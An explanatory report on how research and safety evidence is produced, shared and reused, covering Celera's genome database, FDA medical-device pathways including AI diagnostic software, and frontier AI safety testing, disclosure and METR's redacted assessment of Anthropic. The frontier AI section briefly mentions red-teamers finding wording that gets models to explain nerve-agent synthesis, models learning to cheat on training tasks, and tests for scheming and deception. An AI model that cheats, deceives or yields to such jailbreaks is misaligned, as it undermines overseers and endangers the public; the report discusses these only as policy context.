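Differences in access to the sequences probably best explain the different results. A patent application has to describe the invention, and the US patent office publishes most applications 18 months after filing, even those it later rejects, so scientists could read the sequences in both of the groups Sampat and Williams compared. Their study measures the effect of a patent once the sequence is public, while the end of Celera's protection changed both who could get the data and what they could do with them.

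Other evidence suggests that early publication affects later research. A law that took effect in 2000 brought forward the publication of American patents by about a year and a half. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared these patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the law did not affect. After the change, later patents cited the American ones more often and sooner. But citations are a rough measure of research, and the study covers inventions of all kinds, not just genetic ones.

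Academics could read Celera's data free of charge, so access cannot be the whole explanation. Another difference is that scientists had to agree to Celera's terms before using its data, whereas they could work on a patented gene without knowing that the patent existed, and its owner would rarely find out. Williams cites surveys that found that trouble obtaining data and materials did affect which projects biomedical researchers chose.

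Celera's customers also had a reason to delay projects, because they knew that free data were coming. Waiting for a patent to expire is seldom worthwhile because patents last so long. This difference in the incentive to wait may account for some of the difference in results, but not for the gap between the 2002 and 2003 groups, which lasted for years after both were free.

Some individual patents may also have done harm even if the average effect was zero. Myriad Genetics held patents on two genes that raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and used them to stop other American laboratories from selling tests. A study that checks only whether a gene has any test would find no harm in this case, because Myriad sold one. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that naturally occurring human DNA cannot be patented. The ruling is still debated in Congress. Leonard (2026), a pathologist and past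 president of the association that brought the case, defended it before a Senate committee in July.

### Did the prospect of payment bring the genome forward?

Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, distinguishes a right's effect on later research from its effect on the decision to pursue the first discovery. The Celera study measures only the effect on later research. It compares the research done on Celera's genes with what would have been done if the sequences had been free from the start. But without Celera, those sequences might not have been available to anyone in 2001.

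Celera's arrival seems to have sped up the public project. After Venter's announcement, the project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. Time's *Racing To Map Our DNA* quotes Mark Guyer, an official at the US genome institute: "it would not have happened had it not been for the Celera announcement". When the project later brought its draft forward again, its leaders credited more efficient sequencing, but Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule* notes that some researchers credited the race. Both probably helped, but Guyer's statement carries some weight because he was crediting a competitor.

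Whether Celera's right to charge was worth having depends on how likely the company was to enter without it, as a rough calculation shows. Celera held 1,047 genes for up to one year and 635 for up to two, or at most 2,317 gene-years of protection. Suppose each year of protection meant a lost year of research on that gene, all genes were equally valuable, and there was an even chance that Celera would have entered without the right. The right was then worth having if Celera's entry sped up the sequencing of the other 26,200 genes by more than about a month on average. If the chance of entry without the right was 90 percent, the threshold rises to nearly ten months. Laboratories had already sequenced many of these other genes when Celera began, and if only half could have been sequenced sooner, both thresholds would double.

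It is uncertain how much the right itself motivated Celera. The company raised a billion dollars from investors on the prospect of selling genomic information, according to Scrip's *At Celera, the Swagger is Gone*, and spent $357 million on research and development in its first three financial years. These sums suggest the right mattered a great deal, but Celera also hoped to earn money from patents and from its own drugs and tests. Its parent company made the sequencing machines, so a race to sequence the genome helped the parent's business even if nobody bought the data.

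The database earned hundreds of millions of dollars before Celera closed the subscription service in 2005 and gave the data to GenBank, according to Agres in *Dueling Databases*. Williams suggests that a public body could instead have bought out Celera's rights in 2001 and released the genes at once. Celera would still have been rewarded, and researchers would not have had to wait. The two sides could have started negotiating from the subscription fees that drug companies were already paying, whereas a government valuing a new drug usually has no such starting point. But to attract a company like Celera in the first place, the government would have had to credibly promise such a payment before the sequencing began.

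## Medical devices: followers rely on the first firm's evidence for free

Celera could charge for its work because it controlled who saw the data. A company that wins the first American approval for a new kind of medical device usually has no such control. A competitor can cite the device as soon as the FDA has authorised it, without asking or paying. The law makes competitors wait to rely on the first company's evidence only for the riskiest devices. That wait lasts six years and protects the first company less than it appears to.

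### Three routes to market

The FDA has regulated devices since 1976, and the evidence it asks for depends on a device's risk and on whether a similar one is already on sale.

| Route | Typical device | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | High-risk, such as a pacemaker or heart valve | That this device is safe and effective, usually with its own clinical study |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, and the first of its kind | That the FDA can control the risks with rules for this kind of device |
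| 510(k) | Low or moderate risk, and similar to one already sold | That the device is substantially equivalent to the earlier one |

Most followers use the 510(k) process, named after a section of the law. The follower chooses an earlier device, called the predicate, and shows that its own has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the follower must also show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that its device works as well. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this.

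Before 1997, a device with no predicate automatically counted as high-risk, however harmless it was. The De Novo route lets the FDA create a lower-risk category for it. The agency writes special controls, which are requirements that every later device in the category must meet, and the first device immediately becomes a predicate for its rivals. The first firm also pays almost seven times the 510(k) application fee.

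A follower can cite another follower's device, so small differences can add up. DePuy was able to sell the ASR XL, an artificial hip, in America without a clinical trial because it resembled earlier hips, which in turn resembled even earlier ones. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation. Because DePuy could rely on the earlier hips for free, it avoided a trial that might have revealed the problem.

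### The six-year rule

High-risk devices began with much stronger protection. The FDA's *Guidance on Section 216 of the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act* (2000) explains that the 1976 law barred the agency from ever using one company's approval data to establish that another company's device was safe or effective. In 1990 Congress changed the law to let the FDA use the data starting one year after it approved the fourth device of the same kind. A company could not know when, or whether, the FDA would approve a fourth device, and the agency never applied the rule.

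In 1997 Congress replaced it with a fixed term. Six years after approving a high-risk device, the FDA may use the safety and effectiveness data in the application to approve a competitor's device, but not manufacturing methods, product composition or other trade secrets. The follower cannot see the application, so it cites the summary that the FDA publishes of each approved device and explains why the two devices are similar enough for the old results to apply.

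Data exclusivity for a device like a pacemaker lasts six years, a year longer than the American term for a new drug. Even after it ends, a follower usually needs its own clinical study, because two companies' pacemakers are less alike than a drug and its generic. Their circuits, wires and software differ.

The FDA expected the rule to be more useful for changing the requirements for an entire type of device. In 1999 it proposed moving lithotriptors, machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves, from the high-risk class to the moderate-risk class. It supported the proposal with data from five applications approved in 1991. Such a change lets every later company use the 510(k) route, which saves them far more than permission to cite one study would.

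Lighter requirements seem to encourage new devices. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) compared types of device whose rules the FDA had relaxed with types whose rules it had not. The quantity and quality of new technologies rose where the rules were lighter, most of all among small and inexperienced firms. The old evidence is therefore most useful if the FDA uses it to decide what later companies no longer have to prove.

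### Going first takes seven months longer

The pioneer also teaches the regulator how to assess the new kind of device. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern found that the first high-risk device in a category spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer under review than the first competing device submitted after its approval. The second, third and fourth applicants waited about as long as later ones. An earlier version, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), describes 847 devices in 249 categories, for which companies applied between 1977 and 2007.

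These followers sought full approval with their own evidence, but they benefited because the FDA had already learned what to ask for from reviewing the pioneer's device. Data exclusivity would not remove that advantage, because the FDA could still use what it had learned.

Drugs showed the opposite pattern. Among 693 drugs, reviews were about 2 percent longer for each later place in the order of entry. The FDA has long had a standard sequence of drug trials and a detailed list of what an application must contain. Device trials vary much more, and a device maker often learns what the agency wants only after applying.

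Stern put the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market at $94 million. If investors expect a return of 11.5 percent a year, a delay of 7.2 months costs about $6.7 million, or 7 percent of the total, which is a reasonable estimate. Stern also suggested that the delay could cost 8 percent of a device's lifetime revenue, but this estimate is much less reliable. One large manufacturer got 38 percent of its sales from products less than three years old, and Stern treated that figure as the share of a device's lifetime sales that falls in its first three years. Stern also assumed that late sales are lost, when many may only be postponed.

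The first firm was alone on the market for 3.8 years on average, or 2.8 years for heart and circulation devices, because a competitor still had to design, test and win approval for its own product. This head start may explain why companies keep going first without much legal protection.

Among heart and circulation devices, small independent firms accounted for 7 to 17 percent of the pioneers and 14 to 23 percent of the followers, depending on the definition of "small". Their share of pioneers was lower in all three comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Small firms may also avoid going first because they cannot afford the research, whatever the FDA does.

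### New science or unclear requirements?

The delay could arise because the FDA does not understand a new technology, or because nobody has settled what a good application looks like. Stern tried to separate these explanations using devices that received new category codes although reviewers already knew the basic technology. For example, the FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electric pulses, in the 1980s. Later designs, such as one with two electrodes, received new codes.

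Stern grouped 183 heart and circulation devices into eight technologies, including stents, pacemakers and heart valves. The first device in a new code waited five to seven months longer even when the FDA had approved the same technology before. Stern found no additional delay for the first device of a technology, but with only eight technologies there were very few such devices, and the margin of error was more than ten months in either direction. The study therefore can't rule out that unfamiliar science also causes delay.

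The other half of the evidence concerns FDA guidance documents, which set out what an application for a particular kind of device should contain. The agency received its first application for a drug-eluting stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open and releases medicine, in 2002. It published its criteria in 2008, after receiving applications for five such stents. Stern compared approval times before and after the publication of that document and three others.

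| Device | Average months before guidance | Average months after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Other stents | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Catheters that destroy faulty heart tissue | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 |

After matching these devices with similar ones that had no guidance, Stern estimated a reduction of 6.1 months, or 41 percent. Only 15 applications came after the guidance documents, though. The FDA also presumably wrote each document when it felt ready, so some of the reduction may have come from the experience that made the guidance possible.

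If unclear requirements are the main problem, clearer ones are a better remedy than exclusivity, because they cut the pioneer's costs without keeping anyone off the market. Stern suggests that companies work with the FDA on the criteria before they apply. But a pioneer that helps write the criteria still does unpaid work for its competitors. Longer patents could compensate it for that work. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) cites a model in which three extra years of patent protection for high-risk devices raise development effort aimed at the European Union by about 13 percent. That estimate depends on how strongly companies are assumed to respond to income, as do the results of Goldman and colleagues' simulation for drugs.

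### An AI that diagnoses without a doctor

In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts it among the landmarks of medical AI. The program examines photographs of the retina and determines whether a person with diabetes has eye damage that needs a specialist, without a doctor having to read the photographs. The company tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it detected about 87 percent of those with such damage and cleared about 90 percent of those without it.

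Eyenuk's EyeArt followed in 2020 through the 510(k) pathway, with LumineticsCore as its predicate. AEYE Health entered the category in 2022. Neither company had to persuade the FDA that software could safely make this diagnosis by itself, or work out from scratch how to prove it.

However, the category's special controls require clinical data on each program's own accuracy. Eyenuk tested its program, EyeArt, on more than 900 people at 15 clinics, in a trial about as large as the pioneer's. EyeArt detected around 96 percent of cases, more than the pioneer's program did, and gave somewhat more false alarms, although the two trials tested different patients.

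Data exclusivity would therefore have done little for LumineticsCore. If Congress had barred followers from citing it for five years, Eyenuk would have filed the same trial under a slower and more expensive procedure. Only a ban on selling EyeArt would have protected LumineticsCore's sales, and that would have denied patients a second test that was at least as good at finding the disease.

The FDA publishes a list of authorised AI devices, partly to show developers what it expects of them, according to its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the list reached 1,614 devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and none used generative AI. Radiology accounts for 76 percent of the devices, according to IntuitionLabs, and the great majority were cleared through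 the 510(k) pathway.

These numbers show that free reliance has not kept companies out of medical AI. They are weak evidence on whether it discourages pioneers, because under any rule a category has one pioneer and can have dozens of followers. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that found rapid growth in specialties that rely on images and few devices in many others. This pattern is consistent with companies preferring to follow a pioneer, but it could also arise because images are the easiest medical data to collect and label.

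### Can two programs be equivalent?

A generic drug contains the same molecule as the original, but two programs trained on different data share nothing equivalent. They may give the same answer for most patients and still fail on different patients.

Suppose two programs each miss 100 of 1,000 patients with eye disease. The first misses 10 percent whichever camera the clinic uses. The second misses 5 percent of the 800 patients photographed with a common camera (40 patients) and 30 percent of the 200 photographed with a rarer one (60 patients). A clinic with the rarer camera would miss three times as many cases with the second program as with the first. The first program's trial could not have revealed this, and the second program's own trial would reveal it only if it included enough patients photographed with that camera.

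The FDA accepts predicates that differ considerably from the new device. In February 2018 it granted a De Novo request for Viz.ai's ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. Six months later it cleared Aidoc's BriefCase, which cited ContaCT as its predicate but looks for bleeding in a different kind of scan. Both programs serve the same purpose in the hospital, which is to move urgent cases up the queue. But ContaCT's accuracy at finding clots doesn't show that BriefCase can detect bleeding, so Aidoc had to test that separately on its own set of scans.

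Equivalence makes sense here if it covers the task and how to test it. A follower can reuse the pioneer's answers to questions such as which mistakes matter, what counts as the correct diagnosis and how many patients a trial needs, but not the pioneer's accuracy figures. The risk is assuming that devices in the same category perform similarly, as happened with hip implants.

Requiring new evidence for every program and every use slows the spread of new devices, though. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece, complains that Harrison.ai's chest X-ray program can report 124 findings abroad but only five in the United States. DermaSensor, a device that helps primary care doctors detect skin cancer, reached Europe and Australia three years before the United States. Neither example shows that the FDA was wrong to wait, since the article does not say how accurate the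 program is on the other 119 findings.

### Price's proposals for medical algorithms

In *Big Data, Patents, and the Future of Medicine* (2016), the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price asked how to reward companies for medical algorithms too complex to explain fully. Supreme Court decisions between 2012 and 2014 had made such algorithms hard to patent. Companies could keep them secret instead, but then outsiders couldn't check them or build on them.

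Price suggests regulatory exclusivity as a possible replacement for patents. For a fixed period, the FDA would refuse to approve imitations of a new algorithm, as it does with drugs. Price sees three advantages. The government could set the length of the period to suit the technology, which international patent rules do not allow. The FDA could enforce the right without a lawsuit. And Congress could make disclosure a condition of exclusivity, so others would learn how the developer had built and tested the algorithm.

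The first obstacle is that exclusivity works only if every competitor needs approval, and Price did not think the wish to grant exclusivity was reason enough to require approval. American law still leaves large gaps in that requirement. In 2024 the FDA tried to regulate laboratories' in-house tests as devices, but a federal court struck down the rule the following year. Price, Sachs and Eisenberg (2022) point out in *New Innovation Models in Medical AI* that hospitals and insurers also build their own algorithms. They found that control of data matters more in this field than for drugs and devices, and the ability to satisfy regulators matters less. Exclusivity would do little to reward or restrain a hospital that never applies to the FDA.

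Deciding what counts as an imitation is even harder. A rival can train a different model on different patients and reach nearly the same predictions. A narrow right would protect only against exact copies, which secrecy already prevents, but a broad one might give a single company control over predicting a disease. Developers also update their models, so the FDA would have to decide whether each new version qualified for a new term of exclusivity.

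Price therefore found prizes attractive for algorithms, and wanted governments to treat large collections of health data as infrastructure. A public body could assemble the records and let companies compete to analyse them, provided they disclosed the resulting algorithms. But a prize based on savings to public insurance would undervalue an algorithm that keeps people alive, because the cost of their continuing care would reduce the measured savings.

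Price proposed bounties for other firms that test an algorithm, paid out of the developer's revenue. The first firm to confirm that the algorithm works might receive 1 percent, and each later firm half as much as the one before, so the total would never exceed 2 percent. For an algorithm that earns $50 million a year, the first three payments would be $500,000, $250,000 and $125,000. Firms that found faults would also earn a reward, which would not shrink with each new report.

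This would pay the developer's rivals to produce evidence, whereas exclusivity usually stops them from using the developer's. The firms doing the testing would also have no reason to hide bad results. However, a serious fault may end the algorithm's sales, leaving little revenue to pay whoever found it. Basing the reward on past revenue would fix that. The checkers would also need access to the model, and preferably to the data behind it, which developers would resist.

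*Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (Price 2017) proposes requiring developers to disclose information about their algorithms so that hospitals and insurers can evaluate them alongside the FDA. These checks matter because tests before approval miss a great deal. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price 2026) notes that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that the regular reporting system does not cover problems such as worse performance for particular groups of patients. A clinic with the rarer camera could miss diseased eyes for years without the developer or its followers hearing of it.

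## Frontier AI: who produces, publishes and reuses safety evidence

Clinics could not use LumineticsCore until the FDA had authorised it, but the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents need no authorisation in the United States or the European Union. The companies that build the most capable of these, known as frontier models, do most of the safety testing, judge the results themselves and choose much of what the public can read. Because their rivals need no approval either, data exclusivity like that for drugs would have no effect. AI developers protect valuable results by keeping them secret, as the oil companies do, although they share more than an oil company would.

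### What the evidence costs and who can reuse it

A capability test checks whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or help a novice make a weapon. Specialists have to write realistic tasks, and testers must get the model to perform as well as it can, because a poor attempt would make it look safer than it is. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's guide to complying with its AI law, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests.

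A rival can run the same test on its own model, but it cannot rely on another model's result, just as Eyenuk could not rely on LumineticsCore's accuracy figures. Unlike publishing a drug trial, publishing the tasks can also make the test less reliable for later models, because developers train models on text from the internet, which may then include the answers.

In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make a model break its rules. They might find wording that gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent. The same wording often works on other companies' models, so publishing it lets rivals check for the weakness but also lets attackers exploit it before anyone has fixed it. Under the EU's Code, a developer can delay publication of an outside tester's findings for 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Thirty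 business days, about six weeks, is long enough to fix many faults but too short to protect much of a commercial lead.

Training-incident records describe what went wrong while a company was building a model, such as the model learning to cheat on its tasks. Keeping the records costs little, though working out the cause may take skilled people weeks. A rival about to make the same mistake would gain most from reading them. But a useful explanation may reveal how the company trains its models, and a company that publishes when others don't may look unusually careless. The Code requires developers to report serious incidents and analyse their causes, but these reports go to regulators, not the public.

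Safety methods include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring what it does. The developer pays for the research, including ideas that fail, and a rival can copy the successful ones from a paper. In 2022 OpenAI described how it had trained models on people's ratings of their answers, and other developers soon used similar methods. This training also made the models more helpful, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to develop it. A method that only prevents rare disasters is harder to justify to investors.

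| Evidence | Main cost | What a rival can reuse | How publication could help attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Expert tasks, computing and staff time | The test, but not the score | Tasks may contain dangerous details |
| Red-team results | Skilled people to attack the model | A list of weaknesses to look for | Attacks work until developers fix them |
| Training-incident records | Finding the cause | The warning, and often the remedy | Usually little |
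| Safety methods | Research, including failures | Nearly everything | They may learn how to avoid a filter |

Companies sometimes exchange evidence voluntarily. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic believes no single team could think of every useful test. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also given outside groups early versions of its models. For GPT-5, these groups tested whether the model would scheme or deceive people, how well it could hack, and whether it could plan laboratory work.

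### Relying on an earlier assessment in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. Developers can show that they comply by signing and following the Code of Practice. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies.

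The Code lets a developer skip some duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. It saves work by pointing to an existing assessment, though this is not quite reliance, because no approval follows.

The earlier model must qualify as a "safe reference model". Either it went on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or its developer completed a full assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The company making the comparison must also know enough about the earlier model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

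The new model then has to meet three conditions. Its developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause the harm. The model must score no more than negligibly higher than the earlier one on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, because a higher score on these means a greater ability to do something dangerous. And the developer must not know of any other difference between the models that could materially increase the risk. If the developer is uncertain about any of this, it has to allow a wider safety margin.

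| Duty under the Code | Does it still apply to a "similarly safe or safer" model? |
|---|---|
| Identify the risks and run benchmarks | Yes |
| Send the AI Office a report | Yes, and the report must justify the comparison |
| Have outside experts test the model before release | No |
| Give outside experts free access after release | No |
| Update the report every six months | No, if the comparison holds for every identified risk |
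| Publish a summary of the report | No |

The access condition largely determines whose assessments a company can use. Samwald and colleagues assume that a developer knows enough about its own models, but that it knows enough about a competitor's model only if it has all the information needed to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters. These are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A company that sells access to a secret model would therefore be giving its product to a competitor if it shared them.

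In practice, then, most developers can rely only on their own earlier assessments. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a possible exception, but their developers may not have published everything else that a full assessment needs. The wording may also allow a company to rely on another developer's assessment if it can show in some other way that it knows enough.

The Code does not provide for payment to the first developer. If a competitor wants the necessary access, the first developer can charge for it or refuse. Pesticide makers eventually lose the right to refuse, and the first maker of a new kind of device can neither refuse nor charge. An AI developer has more control over its evidence than either, although no law grants it an exclusive right.

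The rule probably does little for the most capable new models, which usually score higher than their predecessors. It is more useful for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that has already gone through the full process. This seems sensible, since outside experts have limited time and are most needed for the strongest models. However, a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code. Its record in use is some evidence of safety, but much weaker than a full assessment.

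Small differences could also add up, as they did with artificial hips. The Code lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk, and it does not expressly stop a company from using each exempted model as the reference for the next. But if a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the Code gives the developer six months to find another suitable reference or do the work it skipped. The FDA has no equally simple remedy when a predicate device fails.

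A separate exemption lets a developer use a competitor's publicly available model as a point of comparison without payment or inside information. The developer need not follow the Code's security rules for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, because a thief could download the more capable one instead.

Evidence from a competitor can also create work for a developer. A developer must update its report if a serious incident involving a similar model materially undermines its reasons for considering its own model safe. A company that publishes a detailed account of an accident may therefore oblige its rivals to reassess their models.

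### What the public gets to read

European developers must send the AI Office their full reports, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The reports include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove "sensitive commercial information" from it, as well as details that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office can therefore check evidence that other developers and independent scientists usually cannot.

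California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is meant to produce evidence for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own ways of managing risk, but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

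They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The public has no right to read the incident reports.

SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It does not have to publish the missing passages later, even if competitors have since discovered the same thing. The company decides what to redact, whereas EMA makes that decision for European medicines.

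New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of the three states pays a company for publishing more than the minimum. A trade-secret exemption covers some of the most useful evidence, because a detailed account of why a training method made a model safer often reveals how to train a good model.

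### The missing evidence at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If AI systems do more of the work to build their successors, models may become dangerous before anyone has tested them properly. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

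Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about 27 weeks of one person's time. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year, that comes to roughly $210,000, not counting the time of Anthropic's own staff. This is far less than a drug trial costs, so for evidence like this, permission to investigate and publish may be harder to get than funding.

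Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it did so extensively. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

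One argument for these redactions is safety. Evidence about what made Anthropic's research faster may help other companies speed up theirs, which would leave everyone less time for testing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. The public probably loses a good deal from the redactions, because METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers cannot offer their own interpretation of data they have not seen.

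Anthropic's August risk report shows how a public version can omit detail that the private version contains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

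The public wording was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could make this point only because Anthropic had shown it the private version, which counts in favour of the arrangement.

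A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything, by publishing only a summary of it, and readers may not notice this as they would a blacked-out line. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions.

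### On what terms outsiders may publish

METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. According to its website, METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access and free use of their models. Donors pay for evidence that everyone can use, which is one way to overcome free riding. But METR depends on the companies for access, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse to take part in the next.

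In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to study the company from within as "embedded assessors". Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask a group to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What the company controls | What the outsiders keep |
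|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on four companies, May 2026 | Which non-public evidence appears | Editorial control |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | The right to disclose that redactions occurred and whether they mattered |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay | Independent publication |
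| Outside testing after release, EU Code | Delay of up to 30 business days, longer in exceptional cases | Publication after the delay, and protection from retaliation |

For the May report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no say over the conclusions.

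Under these terms, the public can learn that METR considers a risk low, but often can't see the evidence and has to trust METR's judgment. This is a little like Covert and Sweeney's rule for gas wells, under which the regulator announces only whether a well was very good. Their rule works because every driller knows what the announcement means. "Low risk" is much vaguer, and two evaluators may use it differently.

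Delaying a report can matter as much as redacting it. Developers often release new models within months of each other, so a report that appears a few months late may describe a model that most customers no longer use. The EU's limit of 30 business days is therefore valuable, although it covers only outside testing of models already on the market.

### Does any law require approval before release?

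No federal or state law in the United States requires a regulator's approval before a general-purpose model is released. Under the EU's Code, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must give the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer that the office considers to be acting in good faith may send an interim version by then and the rest up to 15 business days later. The Commission can restrict or recall a dangerous model only after it is on the market.

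China comes closer to requiring approval. A company generally has to complete a security assessment and register its chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public. The assessment deals largely with what the chatbot may say.

Some developers have internal checks. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for more independent oversight of OpenAI, cites court testimony that the company's safety committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. This shows that the committee has some power, but OpenAI created it, and the public has few details about when it used that power or why.

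In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

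Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares it with a revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

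If the regulator can only block models, a model goes on sale unless somebody acts in time, whereas an approval requirement keeps it off the market until the developer has produced enough evidence. Requiring approval gives developers a much stronger reason to produce that evidence, but a slow regulator would also delay safe models. An approval requirement would also let the government withhold approval from a follower, which data exclusivity needs.

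### Do developers spend too little on safety?

A developer that does not need approval may still invest in safety, because it loses customers after accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how strong this incentive is. In it, one company provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the AI model gives a customer bad legal advice, the travel agency suffers the damage.

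The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/n^β,

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b sets the size of the avoidable accident costs and β determines how quickly more data reduce them. If β is 0.5, it takes four times as much data to halve the avoidable cost.

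Tsoy found that the provider may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value of that work. It negotiates only after it has spent the money, as did the developers that approached Celera too late, so its customers keep part of the saving.

A simplified version of the model, with fixed sales and no extra training by customers, shows roughly how large the shortfall is. If the provider keeps a share φ of what its customers save, it collects φ^(1/(1+β)) times the amount of data that would be best for the provider and its customers together. With φ and β both at 0.5, it collects 63 percent of that amount, and avoidable accident costs are 26 percent higher than they would be with the full amount.

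Competing travel agencies, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot also helps an agency take customers from its rivals. A legal minimum for safety raises investment by both the AI provider and the agencies. But a very strict minimum may lower profits enough to slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's analysis covers common errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, not catastrophes. It also concerns training that makes a model safer, not the publication of evidence. In the analysis, the provider underinvests in this training even though no other provider copies its work, so free riding by competitors would make the shortfall worse.

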